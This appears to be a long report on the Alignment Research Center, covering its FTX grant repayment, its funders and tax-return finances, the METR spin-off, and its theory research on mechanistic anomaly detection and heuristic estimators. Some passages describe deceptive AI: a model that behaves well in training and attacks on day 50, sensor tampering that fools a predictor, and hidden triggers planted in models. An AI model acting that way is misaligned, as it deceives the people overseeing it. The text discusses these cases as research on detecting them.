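ARC's way out must have looked like a formality in 2022, when FTX appeared to have lost most of its customers' money. But the estate recovered far more than almost anyone had expected. Early in 2024 its lawyers told the judge that they expected to pay customers and other creditors in full, though they would not guarantee it. Later that year the estate filed a repayment plan. The plan forecast more than full repayment for ordinary unsecured creditors, according to *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, written anonymously by someone whose organisation had been asked to return money.

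"Full" meant the dollar value of each claim in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. If a customer had one bitcoin on the exchange, the estate owed them its price at the time of the bankruptcy, not the bitcoin itself. By 2025 the price of bitcoin had risen roughly sixfold, so a payment of 120% of the 2022 price would buy about 0.2 of a bitcoin (1.2 ÷ 6).

The dollar measure has some merit as a way to divide the money that was left, but it doesn't settle what FTX took from people. Customers had different coins, some of which did much worse than bitcoin, and FTX did not have the coins to give back. A court has to fix the claims at some date to divide a limited pool of money. Many customers clearly did not think they had got everything back. As late as May 2026, the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay $54 million to people who had held accounts at FTX, according to Bloomberg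 Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026).

ARC had not said which measure it would use. On the dollar measure, it could reasonably have argued for keeping the money by some point in 2024. But its original argument was about what it owed morally, and on that basis the customers who had lost their coins still had a claim. The update doesn't discuss this question. It also doesn't give the month of payment, so ARC may have paid before the plan was filed.

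ARC's repayment may have done little for customers. If the plan already paid their claims in full, an extra million dollars might go to someone else. The anonymous grantee argued that returned money would end up paying government fines. They also thought that a charity which gave back a grant might be entitled to repayment as a creditor, which would leave little point in returning it. A commenter doubted this, since a charity normally gives a donor nothing of value in return, and an insolvent company is supposed to pay its debts before making donations. The grantee replied that a judge might still think it silly to force repayment for the sake of government fines, and warned that a charity which signed an ordinary settlement would probably give up any claim as a creditor.

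The prospect of full repayment also weakened the estate's legal position in cases that did not allege fraud. A partner at the law firm Morris James raised this point when commenting on the clawback suits for *The New York Times*. Claims that don't allege fraud generally depend on the company having been insolvent when it paid, or having become insolvent by paying, which is harder to argue when all its creditors get their money. ARC may therefore have been better able to resist the estate in 2024 than in 2022, though there is no public sign that it tried.

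### Open Philanthropy's second grant

Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC is dated November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. It was for $1.25 million, exactly the amount of FTX money that ARC said it would return. The date and amount suggest, but do not prove, that Open Philanthropy was replacing the FTX money.

No public source states that Open Philanthropy's grant replaced the FTX money. Open Philanthropy's grant page connects the grant to its own earlier one but doesn't mention FTX or a funding gap, and neither does Good Ventures' copy of the record, *Alignment Research Center*. ARC referred to "supporters" without naming them.

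The link is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Two identical sums in the same month would be quite a coincidence, and ARC was telling the public at about that time that others would make up its loss. Open Philanthropy already knew ARC well, so it could have acted quickly. But $1.25 million is a fairly round number, and FTX filed for bankruptcy with only 19 days of November left. Open Philanthropy may already have been considering a larger grant by then, since ARC had taken on an evaluations team that year and needed more money than in March.

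Open Philanthropy's refusal to help Lightcone repay its FTX grants is weak evidence either way. Lightcone had asked for money that would go to FTX's creditors. A general support grant to ARC would pay for ARC's own work, even if it also made it easier for ARC to return the FTX money. The effect on ARC's finances could be the same, but a funder might well distinguish paying for research from paying another donor's creditors.

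Even if the new grant replaced the FTX grant, it may have provided less money per year. Open Philanthropy spread its $1.25 million over two years, or $625,000 a year. ARC has not disclosed the period of the FTX grant. If FTX had meant the money to last one year, the new grant would have covered only half of ARC's annual loss. At the salaries ARC had advertised, $625,000 would pay between one and a half and four researchers, and the evaluations team also had a claim on that money.

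The change made ARC more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Before the collapse, the FTX Foundation had supplied more than four-fifths of the money from ARC's two largest publicly identified funders. After ARC decided to return that money, its only large gifts from a named donor were Open Philanthropy's two grants, which totaled $1.515 million. ARC's other supporters have not been publicly identified and may have given much more.

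## 2022 to 2023: the change from eliciting knowledge to explaining networks

ARC's theory team had changed its approach by the time Open Philanthropy made its November 2022 grant. The team had found no training score that favoured an honest reporter over one that imitates a human observer, and it now wanted to explain, in a mathematically exact sense, why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Both of Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so ARC was free to make the change.

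The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published on 25 November 2022, presents the new work as a continuation of ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC had listed many strategies for ELK. Its favourite was to "examine the 'reasons' for consistency" in a model's predictions, and over the following year it dropped almost all the others.

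This strategy is appealing because it needs only the easy cases, in which nobody tampers with the vault. If ARC could describe what normally makes the predictor forecast a safe diamond, it could treat a forecast made for any other reason as suspicious, even if the cause was tampering that no human could recognise and label. But nobody had a definition of "reason" precise enough for a computer to use.

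### Looking good for a different reason

In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu described a manufacturer who doesn't know what a bad widget looks like but knows that the average widget is fine. The manufacturer measures every widget and rejects any that are far from the average. This method, called anomaly detection, would not protect the diamond, because a good fake gives ordinary camera readings.

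*Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares the model's internal processes on a new input with those on a set of trusted examples. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that describes the model's output on input *x*, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input *x*\*, the method tries to work out how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the same causes that make *f* vary among the trusted examples. This test can pass an unusual input if the model handles it in the usual way, and can flag an ordinary-looking input if the model does not.

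In the vault, the method would work like this:

1. The owner collects cases in which the diamond really does stay put. The predictor's forecasts for these cases have a very specific pattern, with several cameras showing the same stone from consistent angles in every frame.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, π, of how the predictor's calculations produce this pattern. For a predictor that models physics in detail, π might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms, and that the picture stays the same because the arrangement does.
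3. The AI proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a safe-looking diamond. The algorithm checks whether π accounts for this forecast too.

Suppose that under the new plan a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The fake is made of different atoms, and the two frames match only because the robber built it to look like the diamond. The explanation π no longer applies, so the owner rejects the plan without needing to know how the trick worked. Christiano thought that even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the check. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but a theft is a disturbance large enough to move them.

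The same check might catch an AI that behaves well only while it is waiting for an opportunity. Xu discussed a model that checks the date every day and attacks on day 50, after training that covered only the first 40 days. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, which raises an alarm even if nobody knows what the model is about to do.

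But many harmless things are also new. Xu acknowledged that a crude detector would flag the date "2024" the first time a model trained before 2024 encountered it. In the vault example, if the training cases include no robberies, stopping a robber is also an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to be safe. A detector that can't distinguish a clever defence from a faked picture would reject the very plans the owner wanted a powerful AI for.

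Christiano's suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A robber who fakes the readings has to tamper with each sensor separately. The detector could therefore look for the last cause the two readings share, and ignore how the diamond came to be safe. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

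The detector also needs a threshold for how rare a reason must be to count as suspicious. Suppose three reasons account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the safe-looking forecasts in training, and the owner is confident that tampering accounts for less than 1%. Only the 0.1% reason could be tampering, so the detector flags new cases that depend on it. If instead a thousand harmless reasons accounted for 0.1% each, the same rule would flag every case. The owner would then need much cleaner training data and a correspondingly lower threshold.

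### The presumption of independence

A proof would be one kind of explanation, but proving even very simple properties of very small neural networks is infeasible. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed formalizing a kind of argument, weaker than proof, that mathematicians already use informally.

The paper's main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has an efficient formula for how common they are. But near 10,000 about one number in nine is prime, so if whether *x* is prime were unrelated to whether *x* + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one *x* in 85. This estimate uses the *presumption of independence*. When we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if someone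 points out a connection.

If *x* is a prime above 2, then *x* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections between the two numbers lower that chance, and all the known corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30%. A correction can also reverse a prediction. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers that are both prime, but one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

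Christiano and colleagues credited the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this way of reasoning in nearly the same form in 2012. They wanted a computer program that could apply it. A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π about X, and returns a best guess of X, which ARC later wrote as G(X | π). Unlike a proof checker, which can't verify a claim without a valid proof, the estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments, and changes it as arguments are added.

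The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have.

- It gets constants right, so G(*c* | π) = *c*.
- Its estimates add up, so G(*a*X + *b*Y | π) = *a*G(X | π) + *b*G(Y | π).
- It respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is never negative, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator sees.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
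- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

Simple estimators quickly violate these conditions, though each sounds easy to meet. Suppose an estimator guesses the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Take two numbers A and B, each either 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The estimator puts AB at ½, because AB is also either 0 or 1. For the same reason, it gives ½ for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

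Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and could state two of the six only informally. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, tracks a chosen set of correlations through a calculation and treats the rest as zero. It often gives impossible answers, such as probabilities below 0 or above 1. The paper therefore mainly states a problem. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), continued this work by studying some of the properties for logic circuits, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

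### A circuit with three inputs

The paper suggests starting with logic circuits because they are simple and, like neural networks, are long sequences of small calculations. The question is how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random.

Christiano and colleagues give an example with three input bits, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. The following circuit reproduces their numbers. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, an AND gate if both are, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. One OR gate takes *z*₁ and *z*₂, another takes *z*₂ and *z*₃, and an XOR gate takes *z*₁ and *z*₃. Two AND gates each combine the output of one OR gate with the output of the XOR gate. A final XOR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates to give the circuit's output.

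Each OR outputs 1 with probability ¾ and the first XOR outputs 1 with probability ½, so each AND outputs 1 with probability ¾ × ½ = ⅜. The output is 1 when exactly one AND outputs 1, which has probability ⅜ + ⅜ − 2*p*. Here *p* is the probability that both ANDs output 1, and it is the only term left to estimate.

| What the estimator has noticed | Estimate of *p* | Estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 |
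|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it treats the ANDs as independent | ⅜ × ⅜ = 9/64 | 30/64, or about 47% |
| Both ANDs use the same XOR | ½ × ¾ × ¾ = 9/32 | 3/16, or about 19% |
| The two ORs also share an input, so both are 1 with probability ⅝ | ½ × ⅝ = 5/16 | 1/8, or about 13% |
| When the XOR is 1, only one of *z*₁ and *z*₃ is 1, so both ORs are 1 only if *z*₂ is | ½ × ½ = ¼ | 1/4, or 25% |

The last row is exactly right, since two of the eight possible inputs make the circuit output 1. The paper gives only the 30/64 and the true value, but the steps between them illustrate a point it stresses, that using another true fact can make an estimate worse. This happens in the third row, which uses a fact that the second row ignores. No estimator can avoid this, because a valid argument may reveal one effect but not another that would cancel it.

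A dishonest person could therefore mislead an estimator by choosing which true arguments to show it. Christiano and colleagues found cases where such a person could push the estimate up or down forever, and where hearing from two opposing debaters would not help. All their cases involved rather badly behaved quantities. They said that if this could also happen with ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

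### Why not prove it, or just run it?

For a circuit this small, you can prove the answer by trying all eight combinations of inputs. With 300 inputs, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so a proof needs a shortcut that rules out every other correlation. A heuristic argument is much easier to make because it only has to include the correlations people have found so far, but it can be wrong.

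Sampling means running the circuit on many random inputs and counting the 1s. A thousand runs of the small circuit would give about 250. In one way this is better evidence than the first three rows of the table, because sampling can't overlook a correlation. ARC objected to relying on it because very rare events don't show up in any feasible number of runs, whereas an argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes quickly tell a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup> from one of 2<sup>−512</sup>. ARC also objected that sampling doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does, and would work just as well if someone had scrambled the wiring beyond recognition. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs that explanation because it has to compare the reasons behind two outputs that look the same.

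The researchers could not express this second objection mathematically. Their definition of a heuristic estimator includes programs that sample. They wanted a narrower class, which they called "deductive", but couldn't define it.

The first objection was easier to act on, and in 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around outperforming sampling (*Competing with sampling*, 2025).

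### The weakest step

An estimator evaluates arguments but does not find them, so even a perfect one would not be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: defining explanations, finding them for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a new case fits. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. It had no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible, and called this the main technical risk.

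ARC hoped that an explanation of a model's behavior need not be much harder to find than the model itself. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. An explanation of one of its behaviors might be just as long, far too long for a person to read, but a computer could perhaps learn it alongside the model. ARC knew that explanations can't always be this easy to find, because very simple rules can produce patterns that take much longer to describe than the rules do.

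A deeper worry is that a model might use two quite different mechanisms that no fast program can tell apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. The test raises a random number *a*, smaller than *n*, to the power *n* and checks whether dividing the result by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Primes pass for every *a*, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who knew only this test and asked an AI for a number that passes might get 561 and believe it was prime. A faked picture of the diamond could be like 561 if the predictor can detect only whether a picture passes the check.

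Mathematicians did not have fast tests that catch 561 until the 1970s. Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. He had no counterexample, but he doubted a claim that sweeping. If it is false, most other approaches also have a serious problem. A reporter cannot be trained to make a distinction that no efficient program can make, whichever strategy in the ELK report is used.

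A 20% chance of success is low, but a funder could reasonably accept it given how valuable a complete solution would be. ARC also expected most of its impact to come from partial results. For example, interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, could use a precise definition of explanation to measure their progress.

ARC raised the objection that its approach might just move the hard part of alignment into "finding explanations". It answered that finding an explanation is an ordinary search problem once "explanation" is defined, and that many alignment problems aren't defined well enough to be treated as search problems. This is a good answer if ARC can find a suitable definition.

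### The 2023 matrix prize

Cumulant propagation can give impossible answers, and this led to a question that outsiders could work on without knowing anything about alignment. Suppose a network computes five quantities, *y*₁ to *y*₅, each with a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Neighbouring quantities have a covariance of 0.9, which means they nearly always rise and fall together. Nobody has computed the other covariances. To estimate the variance of *y*₁ − *y*₂ + *y*₃ − *y*₄ + *y*₅, cumulant propagation treats the unknown covariances as zero and gets 5 − (2 × 4 × 0.9) = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

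In this case there is a good way to estimate the missing covariances. If *y*₁ moves with *y*₂, and *y*₂ with *y*₃, then *y*₁ and *y*₃ presumably move together too, with a covariance of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Filling in all the gaps this way gives a variance of about 1.06. ARC wanted a fast method that would work for any pattern of gaps.

In *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023), the center offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two versions of this problem. Both concern an *n* × *n* table of covariances of which only *m* entries are known. A table is *positive semidefinite* if no combination of the quantities whose covariances it lists would have a negative variance.

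- Given the *m* entries, including the whole diagonal, can a computer tell in roughly *n* × *m* steps whether the gaps can be filled to make the table positive semidefinite?
- If the *m* entries come from multiplying a known table A by its own mirror image, can a computer find some positive semidefinite table that agrees with them, again in roughly *n* × *m* steps?

The problem was difficult only because the method had to be fast. With 1,000 quantities and 10,000 known entries, *n* × *m* is ten million, while computing the full table in the second version by the ordinary method takes about a billion steps. ARC would also pay for a convincing demonstration that no fast enough method exists.

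The contest ran until the end of September, longer than the three months ARC had planned, and nobody solved either version. ARC paid three awards of $500 for partial progress, one of them shared by two people, according to its *Matrix completion prize results*. The $1,500 total is about 0.5% of the $274,000 ARC had spent on the ELK prize.

ARC had also hoped that each extra decimal place of accuracy would add only a fixed amount of work. By the end of the contest, it doubted that this was possible. It guessed that a weaker version was possible, in which each extra decimal place multiplies the work, but thought even this would be challenging. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions of the weaker kind in January 2024, after the contest had closed.

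The work ARC paid for led it to conclude that it had not missed an easy solution, and it stopped expecting an estimator to keep every variance non-negative at once. Around the same time, Neyman proved that no fast estimator can have the other properties ARC wanted and also give a non-negative estimate whenever someone has proved that a quantity is non-negative for every input. The proof assumes that two classes of computing problems, P and PP, are different, as nearly all experts believe. ARC settled for a weaker requirement, under which an estimator could give a negative variance for some combination of quantities as long as it corrected that estimate once someone supplied a proof about that combination.

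Outsiders could judge ARC better by the matrix problem than by the much larger ELK contest, where the results depended on ARC's own judgment. Any competent computer scientist could check Neyman's proof or a solution to the matrix problem. But a funder could not tell from either result how much closer ARC was to a safe AI.

### What a grantmaker could see in 2023

A grantmaker deciding in 2023 whether to renew ARC's support would have found one long paper, several informal posts and, late in the year, the result of the matrix prize. ARC had no method that ran on a trained network. It had suggested experiments for others to run, such as detecting when a hidden trigger planted in a model had caused the model's output, but its own work on that problem was still theoretical.

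ARC had also made some predictions that the grantmaker could check. In November 2022 it hoped to publish an improved algorithm soon, and in the paper it promised a longer list of worked examples and a private set for testing proposed estimators. In June 2023, about six months after ARC had forecast significant progress, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* still listed the faults in cumulant propagation among ARC's open problems. The forecast was too vague to call wrong on that evidence alone, but nothing ARC had published by then clearly fulfilled it.

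According to the same notice, the theory team consisted of Christiano, Xu and Hilton, with up to three temporary members. Open Philanthropy's second grant could therefore have covered between half and all of the permanent members' salaries, if the evaluations team received none of it.

Some sympathetic readers were unsure how useful the funded work was. In the comments on *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, one wrote that the paper's main contribution was a set of open problems, but that it had not convinced them the problems were useful or interesting. They found it odd that possible uses in machine learning appeared only in a short final appendix. ARC called this "a reasonable perception and opinion". It said the team had concentrated on finding an estimator because it was fairly convinced that one would help, and promised a clearer case within weeks.

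The reply also described a use that would be simple to test. If developers had a program that reliably recognised catastrophic actions, an estimator could calculate how likely a model was to take one, even if the chance was far too small to show up in trials. Developers could then train the model to reduce that chance. ARC wrote that anyone with a working estimator could try this immediately, but in 2023 nobody had one.

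## 2021 to 2024: what the accounts show, with the evaluations team separated out

ARC took in about $20.2 million from 2021 to 2024, but its theory team probably cost only $4 million to $5 million over those years. Most of the rest went to the evaluations team, which took a large part of ARC's savings with it when it left. In 2023, ARC's total income was much larger than the amount it spent on heuristic explanations.

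The figures come from ARC's Forms 990. Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data, reproduces almost every line of the returns for 2023 and 2024. Intellispect, a similar site, has the main accounts for 2022, and Grantable has income, spending and total assets for 2021. The figures are consistent with each other. For instance, the surpluses for 2021 and 2022 add up exactly to the net assets (assets minus debts) that ARC reported at the end of 2022.

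| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $475,650 | $4,466,022 | $10,043,597 | $5,219,369 |
| Spending | $153,352 | $1,425,170 | $6,272,135 | $9,054,183 |
| – theory, direct costs | no split | no split | $938,180 | $1,880,951 |
| – evaluations, direct costs | none | no split | $4,163,939 | $2,085,647 |
| – transfer to METR | none | none | none | $4,553,935 |
| – management and fundraising | no split | no split | $1,170,016 | $533,650 |
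| Surplus or deficit | +$322,298 | +$3,040,852 | +$3,771,462 | −$3,834,814 |
| Total assets at year-end | $323,598 | $4,716,204 | $7,411,763 | $3,691,533 |
| Net assets at year-end | $322,298 | $3,363,150 | $7,134,612 | $3,299,798 |
| Employees | not available | 8 | 28 | 38 |

The employee figures include anyone who was on the payroll at some point in the year, so the 38 for 2024 include evaluations staff who left that spring.

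### What the theory team cost

In 2023 the evaluations team cost more than four times as much as the theory team. Testing AI models takes engineers, computing and a lot of outside help. ARC spent $1.09 million on research contractors that year, according to Siviq, more than the theory team's entire direct cost.

Direct costs leave out shared expenses such as accounting and operations staff. If each team used these in proportion to its direct spending, the theory team's share in 2023 was 18%, or about $215,000, which brings its full cost to roughly $1.15 million. The same calculation for 2024, ignoring the transfer to METR, gives about $2.13 million. The proportional split is a guess, but it makes little difference for 2024, because the theory team would have cost $2.41 million even if it had used all of that year's shared expenses.

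The cost of theory in 2022 can only be estimated as a range. Mark Xu earned $365,792, and ARC gave out $262,000 in grants, close to the $274,000 it had announced in ELK prizes, so theory cost at least about $630,000. It can't have cost more than ARC's total spending of $1.43 million, some of which went to the six people ARC hired for evaluations that year. Including 2021, when ARC had no evaluations team, theory cost between $4.1 million and $4.9 million over the four years.

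That total understates the research's full cost, because Christiano worked without pay. ARC reported that he worked 60 hours a week in 2022 and 40 in 2023, with no salary in either year. Jacob Hilton earned $298,652 in 2023. Paying Christiano a similar salary would have raised the theory team's cost that year by about a quarter. ARC also received donated services and the use of facilities worth $709,495 in 2023 and $455,279 in 2024. Charities leave such gifts out of their income and spending on Form 990, and ARC did not specify which team benefited.

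Five salaries on the theory team came to $1.10 million in 2024, equal to 59% of the team's direct costs. ARC paid Hilton $328,284, Eric Neyman $239,060, David Matolcsi $200,337, Xu $197,284 and Victor Lecomte $137,366. Some of the lower figures may cover only part of the year, since ARC hired three full-time researchers in 2024. It also hosted about eight visiting researchers, up from five in 2023. The new hires and extra visitors probably explain most of the doubling in direct costs from 2023 to 2024. Hilton was running ARC by then, but ARC noted in its return that his promotion from researcher had not raised his pay.

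### The separation from METR

The evaluations team was called METR by December 2023, but ARC kept paying for it until the two organisations completed their split in May 2024. ARC's only grant to another organisation that year was $4,553,935 to METR, with the purpose "program spin-off". All but $76,766 was cash. The remainder matches, to the dollar, the depreciated value of the equipment that left ARC's books during the year. METR seems to have taken practically all of ARC's equipment, because ARC ended the year with only $134 worth.

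The transfer accounts for the whole of ARC's 2024 deficit. Without it, ARC would have had a surplus of $719,121.

METR received an amount equal to 64% of ARC's net assets at the start of the year. This was not obviously a bad deal for the theory team, since evaluations had made up 82% of ARC's direct programme spending in 2023 and some donors had given money specifically for that work. ARC held $1,146,000 in donor-restricted funds at the end of 2023 and none a year later. Its return did not identify what the funds were restricted to, but evaluations seem the most likely purpose.

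METR's finances overlapped with ARC's in 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax return, lists income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million for the year. METR's net assets at the end of the year exactly equalled its surplus for the year, so it must have started with nothing and counted ARC's transfer as income. About a third of METR's income was therefore money that donors had originally given to ARC, and adding the two charities' incomes together counts $4.55 million twice. Several people also drew pay from both organisations. Beth Barnes, for example, earned $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from a related organisation, which must be ARC.

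Leaving out the transfer, ARC spent $4,500,248 in 2024. It finished the year with $3.69 million in total assets, including $3.16 million in cash and $490,179 that METR still owed it. At an estimated cost of $2.13 million a year, the cash could have kept the theory team at the same size for about 18 months, until the middle of 2026, without new funding. ARC's total assets would have covered less than ten months of spending at the 2024 rate, but nearly half of that spending was the direct cost of evaluations, which ARC no longer had to pay for.

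ARC's money might have lasted a little longer if it had earned more interest. ARC reported investment income of $54 for 2023, when its savings and temporary cash investments grew from $3.0 million to $6.2 million. A 4% return on the average of those balances would have been about $183,000, which is most of a researcher's salary, and short-term US interest rates were above 4% at the time. ARC may have recorded some interest under another heading than investment income, but METR reported $36,120 under that heading in its first year.

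### The FTX grant on the balance sheet

At the end of 2022 ARC had debts of $1,353,054, of which $103,054 was ordinary unpaid bills. The other $1,250,000 appears under "other liabilities" and is exactly the amount of FTX money that ARC had promised in November to return. ARC therefore seems to have recorded the grant as a debt, in which case its $4.47 million of income for 2022 would not include it.

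Another possible explanation is that ARC might have received Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant, which was for the same amount, early and not yet counted it as income. But Granted's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile that draws on foundations' tax returns, lists the Good Ventures payment under 2023. If that date is right, ARC did not yet have the money at the end of 2022.

ARC's accounts no longer showed the debt at the end of 2023, but ARC has said that it returned the FTX money in 2024. It may have transferred the money to someone else in 2023, perhaps a lawyer, who then paid the bankruptcy estate the next year. Or it may have stopped treating the grant as a debt and counted it as income.

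The 2024 return doesn't settle the matter. It lists no expense that could be a payment of about a million dollars to the estate, and ARC had no such debt left to pay off. ARC could have subtracted the payment from that year's donations instead. If so, its income would look $1.25 million too high for 2023 and roughly a million too low for 2024. The two errors would mostly cancel over the four years, but ARC's net assets at the end of 2023 would look larger than the amount it could spend.

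### Who gave the money

Jaan Tallinn appears to have given ARC far more than Open Philanthropy did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three recommendations for ARC, all with Tallinn as the funder:

- $2,179,000 for general support, in the second round of 2022
- $3,247,000 for the evaluations team, in the first round of 2023
- $197,000 for general support, in the 2024 round, when METR separately received $204,000

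The three grants to ARC total $5,623,000, or 28% of its income over the four years. These grants are recommendations, so the amounts and dates of Tallinn's actual payments may differ somewhat.

The 2022 recommendation came from a round in the same half of the year as FTX's collapse, and it was much larger than the FTX grant ARC had to give up. Tallinn may well have been one of the supporters who made up that loss, which weakens the case that Open Philanthropy made its own grant to replace the money.

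Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder in the field, published two grants to ARC totalling $1.515 million, a surprisingly small 7.5% of ARC's income from 2021 to 2024. Granted's summary of Good Ventures' tax returns lists only the same two grants, so the foundation probably did not make a large unpublished grant in the years the returns cover. But Open Philanthropy could have helped ARC in other ways, for example by advising other donors or by supporting funds that then gave to ARC, as it did with the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Karnofsky, was ARC's secretary and treasurer in 2022 and stayed on its board until April 2023.

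Some gifts reached ARC through organisations that pass on other people's money. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, another profile compiled from tax returns, lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures' American charity and $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate. Effective Ventures housed several funds and projects, so we can infer little from its name about who decided to support ARC. The Founders Pledge grant was for the evaluations team and may be part of the $3,247,000 that Tallinn gave for the same purpose.

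If it is, the grants from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Effective Ventures make up 43% of ARC's income. If it was a separate gft, they make up 52%. So about half of the money came from sources that aren't identified in any published grant record. This includes all of ARC's income for 2021, since none of the dated grants is from before March 2022.

ARC's returns contain more evidence about these donors, because a public charity has to show that it does not depend too heavily on a few private donors, meaning individuals, companies and private foundations. ARC had to identify each private donor who had given more than 2% of its total support since 2021, or about $404,000, and add up the amounts each gave above that threshold. The total in the 2024 return was $5,098,523.

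The first $404,000 from each donor doesn't count towards this sum, so Good Ventures, which gave $1,515,000, accounts for about $1.11 million of it. Other private donors must account for the remaining $3.99 million. A single donor would have given ARC about $4.4 million, and several would have given more in total. Tallinn could be the donor, or one of them, if he paid ARC directly. The sum also excludes gifts from public charities, including those made through donor-advised funds. Most of ARC's income probably came through public charities or in gifts of less than $404,000.

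Open Philanthropy's 7.5% is also a poor guide to its share of the theory team's funding, because so much of ARC's income was for evaluations. Its two grants covered between none and about a third of the theory team's costs from 2021 to 2024, depending on how ARC divided the money between theory and evaluations. Tallinn's two general support grants, totaling $2,376,000, could have paid for about half. Together, the two funders gave ARC $3.89 million that it could spend on either team, enough to pay for at least four-fifths of its theoretical research.

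## 2024 to 2025: first experiments and a former researcher's criticism

ARC's theory team began testing its ideas on trained neural networks in 2024, when its costs roughly doubled. The networks were tiny, and in the main experiment the method closest to ARC's own ideas performed worse than more conventional ones. The following year David Matolcsi, who had worked on the team from October 2023 to January 2025, published three posts explaining why he had become very sceptical of the plan. Jacob Hilton replied to some of his objections, and Christiano replied to more of them in 2026.

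### Scoring an explanation in bits

ARC wanted computers to search for explanations, so it needed a way to score them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Hilton published in June 2024, proposed adding two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both quantities are measured in bits, and the best explanation has the lowest total. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The first quantity grows whenever the explanation relies on something that just happens to be true, and the second shrinks as the explanation makes the observed fact more likely.

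Hilton's example is a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same inputs, and a final gate that combines them.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
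| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit to the explanation, because the gate could have been an AND, but reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates alone saves hardly more bits than it takes to describe. But together with the last pattern, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so combining them with OR always gives TRUE. Hilton had built the circuit by copying and negating a random half, so there was no reason to expect a better explanation.

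The score also gives sensible results for networks that memorise facts, since a plain list of the facts is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. ARC hoped to use gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to find low-surprise explanations while a model was still learning.

It is hard to decide how many bits each observation should count for. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit only if AND was the only alternative. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would count as two. ARC told a reader that this arbitrary choice of alternatives was an obstacle to formalising the idea and that it had not solved the problem. The alternatives are much harder to identify for a trained network than for a circuit someone built from two kinds of gate.

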